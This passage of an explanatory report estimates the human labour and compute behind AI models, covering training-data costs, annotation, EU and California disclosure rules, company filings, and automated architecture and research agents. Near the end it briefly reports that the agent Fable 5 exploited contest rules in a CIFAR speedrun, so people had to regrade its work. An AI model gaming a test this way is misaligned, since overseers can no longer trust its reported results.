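By comparison, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, filed under EU law, mentions only that part of the data came from "acquired physical texts". The court record concerns earlier models, so it doesn't show which books Opus 5 trained on. Lawsuits also give an uneven picture of the data because the evidence concentrates on what the plaintiffs own. The authors' case produced much information about books but little about code or ordinary web pages.

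### What it would cost to rewrite the text

Most of the labour in training data came from people who wrote books, web pages and code for other purposes. Developers also pay annotators to label examples, rank answers or demonstrate tasks, and employ engineers to collect and filter the data.

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimate what it would cost to pay people to write the training text from scratch. They studied 64 language models from 2016 to 2024 and deliberately chose low figures for the cost of writing. They assume writers produce 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. The resulting cost is $2.14 per 1,000 words, or $150 for a novel.

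DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At a typical 0.75 words per token, the calculation is:

15 trillion × 0.75 = 11.25 trillion words

11.25 trillion ÷ 1,800 words an hour = 6.25 billion hours

6.25 billion × $3.85 = $24 billion

DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, so rewriting the text would cost about 4,300 times as much. Kandpal and Raffel give a ratio of 6,000. Counting each token as a whole word would raise the rewriting cost to $32 billion and the ratio to about 5,700, which may explain most of the difference. Both 4,300 and 6,000 are well above the range of 10 to 1,000 in their abstract, while their ratio for GPT-4, 300, is within it.

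6.25 billion hours is about 3 million years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year, compared with the 15 to 40 researcher-years estimated for AlphaGo. But Kandpal and Raffel estimate the cost of replacing the text, while the AlphaGo figure is a rough estimate of the developer's own work. DeepSeek would have needed the same 15 trillion tokens however many trials it took to find its design. Many developers also train on the same web pages, so adding up the cost of replacing several models' training data would count the same writing repeatedly.

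The estimate is a very low price for good writing. By this method, a text the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, whereas the 15th edition cost $32 million to produce, excluding printing. But a developer that had to pay for every word would probably buy much less text and choose it more carefully, since a lot of web text is repetitive or poor.

The training costs in the comparison are also incomplete. They cover hardware and energy but leave out most exploratory compute, and they include staff for only a few models. If DeepSeek's total compute cost was 2 to 6 times that of its final run, the ratio of 4,300 would fall to between about 700 and 2,150, and the replacement cost of the text would still be far larger than the training cost.

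Kandpal and Raffel conclude that developers should pay the people who wrote their training text. They also discuss the objection that a model learns from text much as a person does, and that a programmer promoted after reading a useful blog post doesn't owe the blogger a share of the raise. Whether developers owe this money does not change how much effort they have already put in.

### Paid annotation and training environments

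Annotators' work is part of the developer's own effort, even when a contractor employs them. Kandpal and Raffel cite pay of roughly $1 to $50 an hour in 2023 across all kinds of annotation. Developers have since hired more specialists, such as lawyers, doctors and programmers. Mercor, which recruits them, said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day at an average of over $85 an hour. Dividing the two figures gives about 17,600 hours of work a day, or about 2,200 people working eight-hour days.

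Mercor's workforce is large compared with the research teams behind earlier systems. But Mercor serves several AI companies and has competitors, so its total can't be assigned to one model. Some of the work may go into testing models rather than training them.

Developers also pay for training environments, which are simulated workplaces or pieces of software where a model attempts tasks and gets a score. Someone has to build the software, write the tasks and make sure that the scoring rewards only correct work. *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $85 an hour, $1 billion would pay for about 11.8 million hours of labour, or 5,900 years of full-time work. The real amount would probably be much lower, because the price also covers computing, software and the supplier's profit. Anthropic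 may also have spent more or less than it discussed.

Even less is known about the engineers who collect and filter data. IBM, for example, reported that processing Granite 3 8B's data cost $4 million, but did not separate staff costs from computing costs. Dividing the whole amount by an engineer's salary would therefore overstate the labour.

### What developers have to disclose

California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish the sources and size of their training data, the period the data covers, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, according to ConductAtlas' *California AB 2013 AI Training Data Transparency*. Developers must also disclose whether they cleaned or modified the data and, for labelled data, what types of label they used. The law does not require them to disclose the number of annotators, their hours or their pay.

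The requirements are also loose. The law asks for a "high-level" summary but doesn't define the term, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). The law contains no specific penalties, according to Mondaq. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published their documents by the deadline, and Goodwin expects other developers to model theirs on the first ones. xAI instead sued, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets, according to the law firm Mintz (2026).

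The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers data from every stage of training. Developers must name large public datasets, describe their other sources and summarise the main websites they crawled. They don't have to disclose the exact mix. They report the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom.

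Few developers complied at first. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only five documents to assess in January 2026, none of them from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. They scored each on up to 242 points. The Swiss open model Apertus did best, while a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 got an F for usefulness. The document's answer to whether Microsoft had used public data to train the model is that the company follows the laws on personal information.

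In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Later that month it sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by researchers in Dublin, listed 80 summaries, compared with eleven in Maynard's compilation. The researchers could find no summary for another 46 models that appeared to need one.

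The summaries are still vague. In August, the same group reviewed 39 of them in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most developers that used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, did not identify the version, so outsiders can't look up which pages it contained. None mentioned data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training.

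OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text in the highest range, more than 10 trillion tokens. If the model trained on all of it at least once, the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token gives at least 6 × 10^24 FLOP for every 100 billion active parameters. The latest data is from 6 August 2026, four weeks before the release, so OpenAI was probably still training the model in its last month of development. The company also names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data, which can replace some human annotation. By Kandpal and Raffel's method, paying people to write 10 trillion tokens would cost $16 billion, but an unknown part of the text is synthetic, so this is not a reliable minimum for the cost of the human writing.

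The summaries are least informative about paid labour. The EU template puts human-labelled data in a section for "other sources", which requires only a description. OpenAI's entry there mentions vendors and "experienced professionals" who created examples of office work, but gives no numbers. Anthropic's entry mentions only physical texts, although its summary elsewhere lists preference data, which usually comes from people or models comparing answers. Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude 4, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, listed data-labelling services and paid contractors as sources. Someone who read only the "other sources" section could wrongly conclude that Anthropic paid nobody to label data.

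## Company accounts as evidence of research effort, 2024–2026

Company accounts cover some of the labour costs that training-data summaries leave out. A company that sells shares to the public has to publish its revenue and main expenses, which for an AI developer often include pay and computing. MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic have done this since late 2025. Before then, outsiders usually had to estimate a developer's staff costs starting from the list of contributors to a technical paper.

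### Pay estimated from contributor lists

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated the full development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. They counted researchers, engineers and managers as staff, but not the people who run data centres. Their calculation was:

staff cost = contributors × share of full-time work × annual pay × years of development

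The number of contributors comes from the developer's paper, and the other three values are rough estimates. For most of the models, the team assumed that a contributor spent between 5% and 80% of full-time work on the project, with a median of 20%. They used two websites that collect salary data to put annual pay at $210,000 to $690,000, with a median of $330,000. OpenAI listed 284 contributors to GPT-4, so at the median values each year of development would cost:

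284 × 0.20 × $330,000 = $18.7 million

This corresponds to 57 researcher-years per year of development. The figure would be 14 if everyone had worked 5% of full time, and 227 if everyone had worked 80%.

Gemini Ultra's paper lists 941 people, so the researchers estimating the effort behind it assigned different workloads to different roles. They assumed that each of the 428 people in the lowest category did about 1% of a full-time job, and they suspect that even this is too high.

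On these assumptions, staff accounted for 29–49% of development cost. Excluding equity (company shares that employees receive as part of their pay), the figure was 19–33%. Equity makes such a difference because its assumed value ranged from $35,000 to $490,000 a year, while base salaries ranged only from $140,000 to $160,000.

The staff share also depends on how much compute went into development, which Cottier and colleagues had to assume. They took total compute to be 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2, drawing partly on OPT-175B and BLOOM. Suppose staff make up 40% of a model's cost and compute 60% when the ratio is 2.2. If the true ratio is 10, compute costs 4.5 times as much and the staff share falls to:

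40 / (40 + 60 × 10/2.2) = 13%

The cost estimates also depend on how chips are priced. The team counted only the value that chips lost while OpenAI was using them for GPT-4. By this method, the final run cost about $40 million, although the hardware would have cost $800 million to buy. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average, which would make staff a smaller share of the total.

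Accounts from two Chinese companies allow a rough check on estimates of the staff share of costs. Epoch AI found that MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year. Staff therefore made up 25% of the combined total at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai, just below the lowest estimate that includes equity. These figures cover all employees, so the share for research staff alone would be lower. Both companies also rent most of their computing, which makes it more expensive than it would be under Cottier and colleagues' method.

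### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek said that training had taken 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. It assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million

The following month, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Many news reports and commentators treated $5.6 million as the cost of developing a leading AI model and compared it with the billions of dollars that American companies were spending each year. They were comparing a single training run with the computing budgets of whole companies.

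DeepSeek said its training cost figure excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Because the figure was calculated by multiplying chip-hours by a rental price, it also leaves out salaries and the cost of acquiring data. The training would have taken about 57 days on the cluster's 2,048 chips. Buying those chips at an assumed $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million, though DeepSeek could also have used them for other work.

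The figure is plausible as the cost of V3's final training run, but it was a mistake to treat it as the cost of developing the design. By the usual formula, V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Dividing that by the chip-hours gives 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, a third of an H800's peak speed for 16-bit numbers. Actual utilisation was lower, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, for which the chip's peak speed is higher.

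### The share that goes to final runs

Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' R&D compute spending went on final training runs. For OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate by Epoch AI that about $500 million of the $5 billion it spent in 2024 went on the final runs of released models, including GPT-4.5. MiniMax and Z.ai published their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, but not the cost of each run. Denain and Wu therefore calculated this from training compute:

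cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Training a model that needs 10^24 FLOP on H800 chips, which have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, would take 1.12 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost $2.2 million.

The true utilisation and price are unknown, so the researchers assumed 15–35% for utilisation and $1.50–$3.00 for the hourly price. In the example, the cheapest combination gives $1.2 million and the most expensive $5.6 million. To account for this uncertainty, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation that drew 50,000 random sets of values and recalculated the total cost for each. For models without a precise compute figure, the simulation also drew the training compute from a range.

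Each draw used one utilisation figure and one price for all models, because both depend largely on market conditions and the chips of the period. With separate values for each model, high and low errors would have partly cancelled out, and the totals would have looked more certain than they are.

Reinforcement learning needs its own utilisation range because the model spends much of the time generating answers, which uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu give this range as 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix. The lower range would make the same number of operations cost about three times as much, which could matter for reasoning models.

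They matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later, because a developer pays for most of the work before a model comes out. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, for example, but counts towards OpenAI's spending in 2024. If the cost of final runs doubles every year, a lag that is one quarter too long raises the estimated share by about 19%. An expensive model that falls just inside or outside the period can change the estimate more.

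| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share for final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| R&D compute ÷ final runs | 10.4 | 4.4 | 8.1 |

The companies therefore spent about $10, $4 and $8 on total R&D compute for every dollar spent on final runs. OpenAI's and Z.ai's multipliers are above the range of 2 to 6 estimated from the logs of individual language-model projects. A company's total also includes basic research, unreleased models and early work on later models, which a project's log may leave out.

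MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because much of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that its final run cost $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4–23.5%, so the multiplier could be from about 4 to 16. The 12.2% is probably too low, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but not the compute used to develop them.

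The totals also have problems. Epoch AI's breakdown gives MiniMax $142 million of R&D compute for three quarters, while Denain and Wu use $141 million for the same three quarters plus the fourth, so either one figure is wrong or the two cover different costs. If the $141 million leaves out the fourth quarter, the estimated share of MiniMax's R&D compute spending that went to final training runs is too high. Z.ai's share is probably too high as well, because its total mostly covers rented computing and omits some equipment that the company owns or leases.

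If the $5.6 million DeepSeek-V3 run accounted for 9.6–22.6% of the company's R&D compute spending on the model, the total would be $25–58 million. This is only a guess by analogy, since DeepSeek has not published its research spending.

### Why spending differs from computation

The shares measure dollars, and a dollar spent on experiments usually buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run. Chips sit idle between experiments, and some jobs fail or need debugging. A team has more reason to keep the hardware busy during a large final run.

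Suppose a company spends 10% of its budget on final runs at 40% utilisation and 90% on exploration at 20% utilisation, using the same chips at the same price. The share of operations that goes to final runs is:

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 18%

This company's research budget is 10 times the cost of its final training runs, but its research compute in FLOP is only 5.5 times the compute used in those runs. Multiplying the final runs' FLOP by 10 would therefore overestimate its research compute by about 80%.

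### Do followers need less exploration?

Companies behind the frontier can learn from the leaders, for example through distillation (training on another company's outputs). If this saves them a lot of exploration, they should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final training runs than the leaders do.

MiniMax fits this prediction better than Z.ai. If both had needed as much R&D compute per dollar of final runs as OpenAI, MiniMax would have spent $332 million instead of $141 million, and Z.ai $277 million instead of $216 million. By this measure, MiniMax saved $191 million and Z.ai $61 million. But if final runs made up 12.2% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending, its saving falls to about $38 million.

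Even a reliable difference in shares could have other explanations. A company may run fewer experiments because it can't afford more, and one that releases many kinds of model has more final runs to count. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, which seems right given only three companies and such wide errors.

There is separate evidence that followers use distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each exchange contained 10,000 output tokens, priced at $15 per million, the data would cost about $2 million, or 1.4% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending. However, outsiders don't know how many experiments or how much annotation the data replaced. Evidence about Z.ai is weaker. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but the model could have learned this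 from AI-generated text on the web.

Customers who broke Anthropic's terms of service provided an estimated 5–7% of its 2026 revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That is $1.7–2.3 billion of about $33 billion in revenue over nine months. These customers probably include AI companies that train on Claude's answers. The total is far more than the $2 million in the MiniMax example, but it covers violations of every kind and an unknown number of customers.

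### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to list its shares on Nasdaq. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and the amendments to it contain official figures for costs that outsiders had estimated from press reports.

The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates how much of this went on developing models by subtracting the cost of serving customers and the most that free access to Claude could have cost, in billions of dollars:

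8.95 − 2.38 − 0.64 = 5.93

The result is a minimum, because the amounts subtracted are upper limits on the compute used for those purposes. It covers training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, so it isn't quite the same as research compute. Anthropic's own use can include work that doesn't help develop a model, such as drafting a sales presentation, as well as work that does, such as testing a training program.

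By the same method, training, research and internal use took at least 52% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and 66% a year later. The rise doesn't necessarily mean each model needed more experiments. Anthropic runs its chips as a shared pool and does not disclose how it divides them. It also says customers wanted more computing than it had, so the split reflects decisions about how many customers to serve as well as research needs.

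The filing can also be used to check estimates based on press reports. Epoch AI estimated from reporting by *The Information* that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025, a total of $6.8 billion. The actual total was $7.3 billion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report on the draft prospectus quoted by thezvi. Epoch AI's total was about 7% too low, but this comparison doesn't show whether its split between R&D and serving customers was right.

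Anthropic added its third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that compute and infrastructure cost $18.81 billion over nine months. Subtracting the first-half figure leaves $9.86 billion for the third quarter, more than the previous two quarters combined.

Part of this jump came from higher prices. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company spent $5.0 billion on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. Suppose the short-term price was 50% higher and Anthropic had used only multi-year contracts in the first half. Computing per quarter then rose only 1.8-fold, while spending rose 2.2-fold. An outsider who converted dollars into FLOP at a fixed price would overestimate the growth of Anthropic's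 research.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up about 170% in a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The headcount helps to estimate labour's share of development cost, but pay still has to be assumed. If all 5,300 had worked through the first half of the year at Cottier and colleagues' median pay of $330,000, they would have cost $0.87 billion, or 13% of the combined cost of staff and the $5.93 billion of compute. If average pay was three times as high, which is possible at a company whose shares have risen so much, labour's share would be 31%. Both estimates include people who do no research and use the September headcount, which was higher than the headcount earlier in the year.

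### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI has filed confidentially for a share sale, so its prospectus is not yet public. However, the journalist Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, gives OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion, with close to half of the costs going to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing.

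That is roughly in line with the $17 billion or so implied for 2025 by Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, which puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The match is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI also buys computing from other suppliers and some payments to Microsoft may have been for other things. Neither figure separates final training runs from exploration, so Epoch AI's estimate of a 9.6% share for final runs still describes only 2024.

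OpenAI and Anthropic also account differently for sales through other companies' products. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic records all the revenue and pays for the computing, while OpenAI, before 2026, recorded only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the computing. Epoch AI thinks the choice of method could change its compute estimates for both companies by 10–25%.

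SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has also published a prospectus. Its spending on AI infrastructure is a poor measure of xAI's research compute because it rents some of its data-centre capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. Adding that spending to Anthropic's compute bill would also count some of the same chips twice.

### From a company's total to one model

A company's total spending sets an upper limit on the cost of any one model, but usually a very loose one. Under the earlier assumptions of H800 chips, 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, Anthropic's $8.95 billion would buy about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times the largest training run known to Epoch AI in September 2026. The same money would probably buy even more computation on newer chips.

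Suppose one of Anthropic's models took 10^26 FLOP to train. At the same assumed price, the run would cost about $225 million, or 4% of the $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. That money could have paid for anything from one such run and a great deal of exploration to 26 runs and no exploration. If final runs took 9.6% of it, as at OpenAI in 2024, it would have paid for two or three. But that share comes from another company and from a time when post-training used much less compute.

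Spending is also hard to match to particular models. A model released in July 2026 may depend on experiments from 2025, and some of the compute that Anthropic paid for in the first half of 2026 went towards models it had not yet released. If one experiment improves three later models, there is no single correct way to divide its cost among them.

Headcount also gives only a rough estimate of the labour behind each model. Anthropic grew by 170% in the year to September 2026, from about 2,000 employees to 5,300. If that growth was steady, its staff worked about 3,600 person-years over the year. If half of that was research and engineering, spread evenly over six models, each model took about 300 researcher-years. If the share was three-quarters and there were only two models, each took about 1,400. By September 2026 Claude was also writing more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code,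 so even an exact count of human hours would miss part of the work.

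## Automating the design of networks, datasets and experiments

Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but developing a model also means choosing an architecture, assembling data and deciding which experiments to run. Software now does parts of this work too. DeepMind automated the tuning of AlphaGo's search settings, and in the same year two Google researchers automated the choice of a network's architecture.

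### Neural architecture search

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) used a small neural network, the controller, to design image-recognition networks, which detect patterns by sliding filters (small grids of parameters) across an image. For each layer, the controller chooses the filter height and width (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels each), the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64) and which earlier layers feed into it. The filter choices alone give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 options per layer, or 64^15 (about 10^27) possible designs for a 15-layer network.

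The program trains each design on 45,000 small photographs from a dataset called CIFAR-10 and measures its accuracy on 5,000 others. The controller's reward, R, is that accuracy cubed. Its parameters then shift in proportion to:

(R − b) × gradient of log P(choices)

Here b is a running average of earlier rewards, and P is the probability the controller gave to its choices. If b is 0.75, a network with 94% accuracy gets a reward of 0.83, so the controller becomes more likely to make the same choices again. A network with 90% accuracy gets 0.73, so the choices that produced it become less likely.

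Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, on 800 GPUs. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), this took two weeks, which comes to about 269,000 GPU-hours, or 21 per network. They then tuned the learning rate and a few other settings for the best design and trained it fully.

The final network misclassified 3.65% of test images, compared with 3.74% for the best human design of a similar type. Another human design reached 3.46%, but Zoph and Le do not consider the comparison exact, because that network used 1 × 1 filters to reduce its number of parameters and theirs did not. The researchers did much of the work themselves. Their first search produced a network with 5.50% errors. They then added two pooling layers, which shrink the image, at fixed positions, and had the controller design layers in blocks of three, which reduced errors to 4.47%. Finally, they added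 40 filters to every layer by hand, which reduced errors by another 0.82 points to 3.65%, an improvement about nine times as large as the final network's lead over the similar human design.

The controller's feedback did help. In a second search, for a component of a language model, Zoph and Le tried 15,000 of about 6 × 10^16 possible designs, and the controller found better ones than random search did.

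Most of the computation in the image search went into training every candidate from scratch. ENAS, a 2018 method, reduced this through weight sharing, in which candidates with a common component use the same parameters for it. A new candidate can then be scored with little training of its own, but the score is less reliable because the shared parameters are a compromise between many designs.

### Language models that write and test changes

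Zoph and Le's controller could only combine options from a list. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to rewrite program code, so it can make any change that can be written in code. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the steps. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores each new version. The system puts earlier programs into a prompt, and a language model writes a modification for the evaluator to score. The best working programs go into a database for later prompts. To keep the database from filling with near-copies, the system can maintain separate populations of programs, or keep the best program of each length or level of complexity.

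*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve can also evolve programs that search for solutions. The language model takes a lot of compute to run, but it writes each search program only once, and that program then tests many candidates with little compute.

People still have to build and repair the experiment. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small networks that read a language model's internal activity. The researchers set up the task, did a small run, and worked out why the new designs did worse on separate tests than on the score AlphaEvolve was optimising. Then they did a larger run and fixed the computing bottlenecks it caused.

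*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a more specialised system that searches for linear-attention architectures. One part proposes a design and writes its code, another trains and debugs it, and a third analyses the result to inform later proposals. A design's score combines its training loss, its benchmark accuracy and a language model's rating of qualities such as novelty and elegance.

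The search tested 1,773 designs at about 20 million parameters, using around 10,000 GPU-hours. Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet, an existing design. The team then tested about 150 of them at 340 million parameters and the best five at 1.3 billion, which brought the total to about 20,000 GPU-hours.

The best of the five new designs averaged 52.01% on 14 tests, against 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, a strong human design. The weakest beat DeltaNet by only 0.07 points. All five trained 18–32% more slowly than DeltaNet. Each new design trained on 15 billion tokens. In the same time, DeltaNet could have processed 21–48% more text, which might have closed some of the gap.

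ASI-ARCH relied heavily on human research. The team gave it notes on about 100 papers. A language model classified the origin of each design idea, tracing 51.7% to those notes, 38.2% to earlier experiments and 10.1% to neither. In the 105 most successful designs, it traced 6.6% of the ideas to neither. In a later test, notes compiled by GPT-5.5 worked about as well as the human selection, so people may no longer need to prepare them.

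The effort put into specialising ASI-ARCH also mattered. Xu and colleagues compared it with OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, giving each the same language model and 120 attempts. ASI-ARCH produced a valid design in 37.4% of attempts and OpenEvolve in 8.3%. ASI-ARCH's best design lowered training loss by 6.4%, and OpenEvolve's best lowered it by 0.9%.

### Research agents in 2026

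A newer search for linear-attention designs needed far fewer trials. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, used 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra, each with its own notes and a profile of a different scientific field. In each of 80 rounds, one agent proposed a design, two others reviewed it, and another wrote the code. After the first 16 rounds, the system gave the next turn to the agent with the highest score:

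score = average reward + c · √(log N / n)

The reward is how much an agent's design improved on the previous best. N is the number of completed rounds and n is the number that belonged to this agent, with recent rounds counting for more. As in AlphaZero's search, the second term favours options with few trials.

The team trained and tested 63 designs of about 150 million parameters. By the usual formula, each took about 1.35 × 10^19 FLOP, and all 63 together took about 8.5 × 10^20. Training the winning design at 1.3 billion parameters took about 7.8 × 10^20. The ratio of total to final-run compute was therefore about 2.1, at the low end of the range for language-model projects. This ratio leaves out the compute for running the agents and for four more searches the team ran for comparison.

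At the larger size, the winner beat its starting point, Gated DeltaNet-2, in every category. For example, the average on common-sense questions rose from 52.65% to 54.53%. But the search had exaggerated the gain in retrieval, the ability to find information in a long text. The retrieval score rose from 28.9% to 50.0% on the quick test used during the search, but only from 25.8% to 29.8% on the full test at the same model size. Picking the best of 63 designs favours those that happen to suit the quick test.

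Liu and colleagues also repeated the search without the scientific profiles, without the private notes, and with agents taking equal turns. The best design was weaker each time, but they ran each version only once, so some of the difference could be luck.

Other agents have worked on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. In one version, entrants try to reach a target loss in the fewest training steps by changing only the optimiser and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic made about 10,000 runs over two weeks, using 14,000 H200-hours. The best result was 2,930 steps, 2% below the human figure of 2,990, and used a technique that the Claude agent had found in a person's public entry. When the rules required every idea to be new, neither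 agent improved on the baseline.

| Search | Trials | Compute per trial | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, images | 12,800 | 21 GPU-hours | listing the options, placing the pooling layers, adding filters |
| ASI-ARCH | 1,773 | 6 GPU-hours | summarising papers, writing the scoring formula, choosing the model sizes |
| Prime Intellect, first experiment | about 10,000 | 1.4 H200-hours | about 100 interventions, mostly to check progress |
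| Liu and colleagues | 63 | roughly 9 H100-hours at 40% utilisation | writing the profiles, choosing the starting design and the tests |

In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a later experiment, 18 models worked on the same contest without internet access. They started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was by then 2,600. Claude Fable 5's best run reached 2,726 after 8.7 days on eight H200s:

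(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 81.7% of the gap

GPT-5.6 Sol closed 35.9%. Most models came up with similar ideas, all of them close to published methods. The stronger models ran better experiments. They repeated borderline tests and, after each improvement, checked whether older components still helped. Prime Intellect usually launched at least three runs per model and extended the most promising one, so 81.7% is what Fable 5 can reach given several tries, and a typical run would probably do worse.

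In a similar contest on CIFAR-10, Fable 5 cut the record training time from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds by processing smaller images, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on LessWrong. Some of its other apparent gains came from exploiting the rules, and people had to regrade the work to separate these from the real ones.

### Choosing and generating training data

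Developers can automate the choice of data mixture by training small models on different proportions and fitting a curve to their losses. Suppose three small models train on 10%, 20% and 30% code and reach losses of 2.50, 2.44 and 2.46. A parabola through these points is lowest at 22.5%, so the developer would use that share in the final run. With a dozen kinds of data, this method takes many more trial runs. People still decide how to divide the data into kinds and which loss to minimise.

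Model-based filtering automates the choice of individual documents. A language model rates a sample of web pages, a much smaller program learns to predict the ratings, and that program scores the whole collection. Developers used this method to make FineWeb-Edu, the set of educational web pages on which both ASI-ARCH and Liu's agents trained their designs. People write the rating instructions and choose the cutoff score instead of reading the pages.

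Language models can also write training examples. Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) built the *Unnatural Instructions* dataset from 15 human-written examples, which they estimate would take about an hour to write. An OpenAI model used these to generate 68,478 tasks with answers, and rewording expanded the set to 240,670. Only 56.5% of a sample of 200 were fully correct, but a model trained on this data beat models trained on human-curated collections on several benchmarks. The one-hour estimate excludes the human work that went into the OpenAI model.

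In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference pairs (two answers to a prompt, with the better one marked) at equal cost. They estimated that a human pair cost $1.30, based on an earlier project that paid annotators at least $60,000 for about 45,000 pairs. A synthetic pair cost 1.02 cents for general helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summaries. One model wrote the prompt and both answers, then a second judged the answers 32 times, and the majority verdict was used.

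At these prices, $100 buys 76 human pairs or about 9,800 synthetic pairs on helpfulness. The researchers trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data and measured how often a judge preferred the models' answers to reference answers.

| | Synthetic data | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | most of the gain within a few hundred dollars, then level or falling | little gain up to $1,000; at $13,000, better than the best synthetic result for two of the three models |
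| Summaries | most of the gain within $100, then level or falling | still worse than synthetic data at $13,000 for all three models |

Training on a small amount of human data could make a model worse. One model's summaries won 41% of comparisons before training, 20% after training on $300 worth of human data, and 53% after $15,600 worth. Splitting $13,000 between human and synthetic data generally gave worse results than using the better kind alone.

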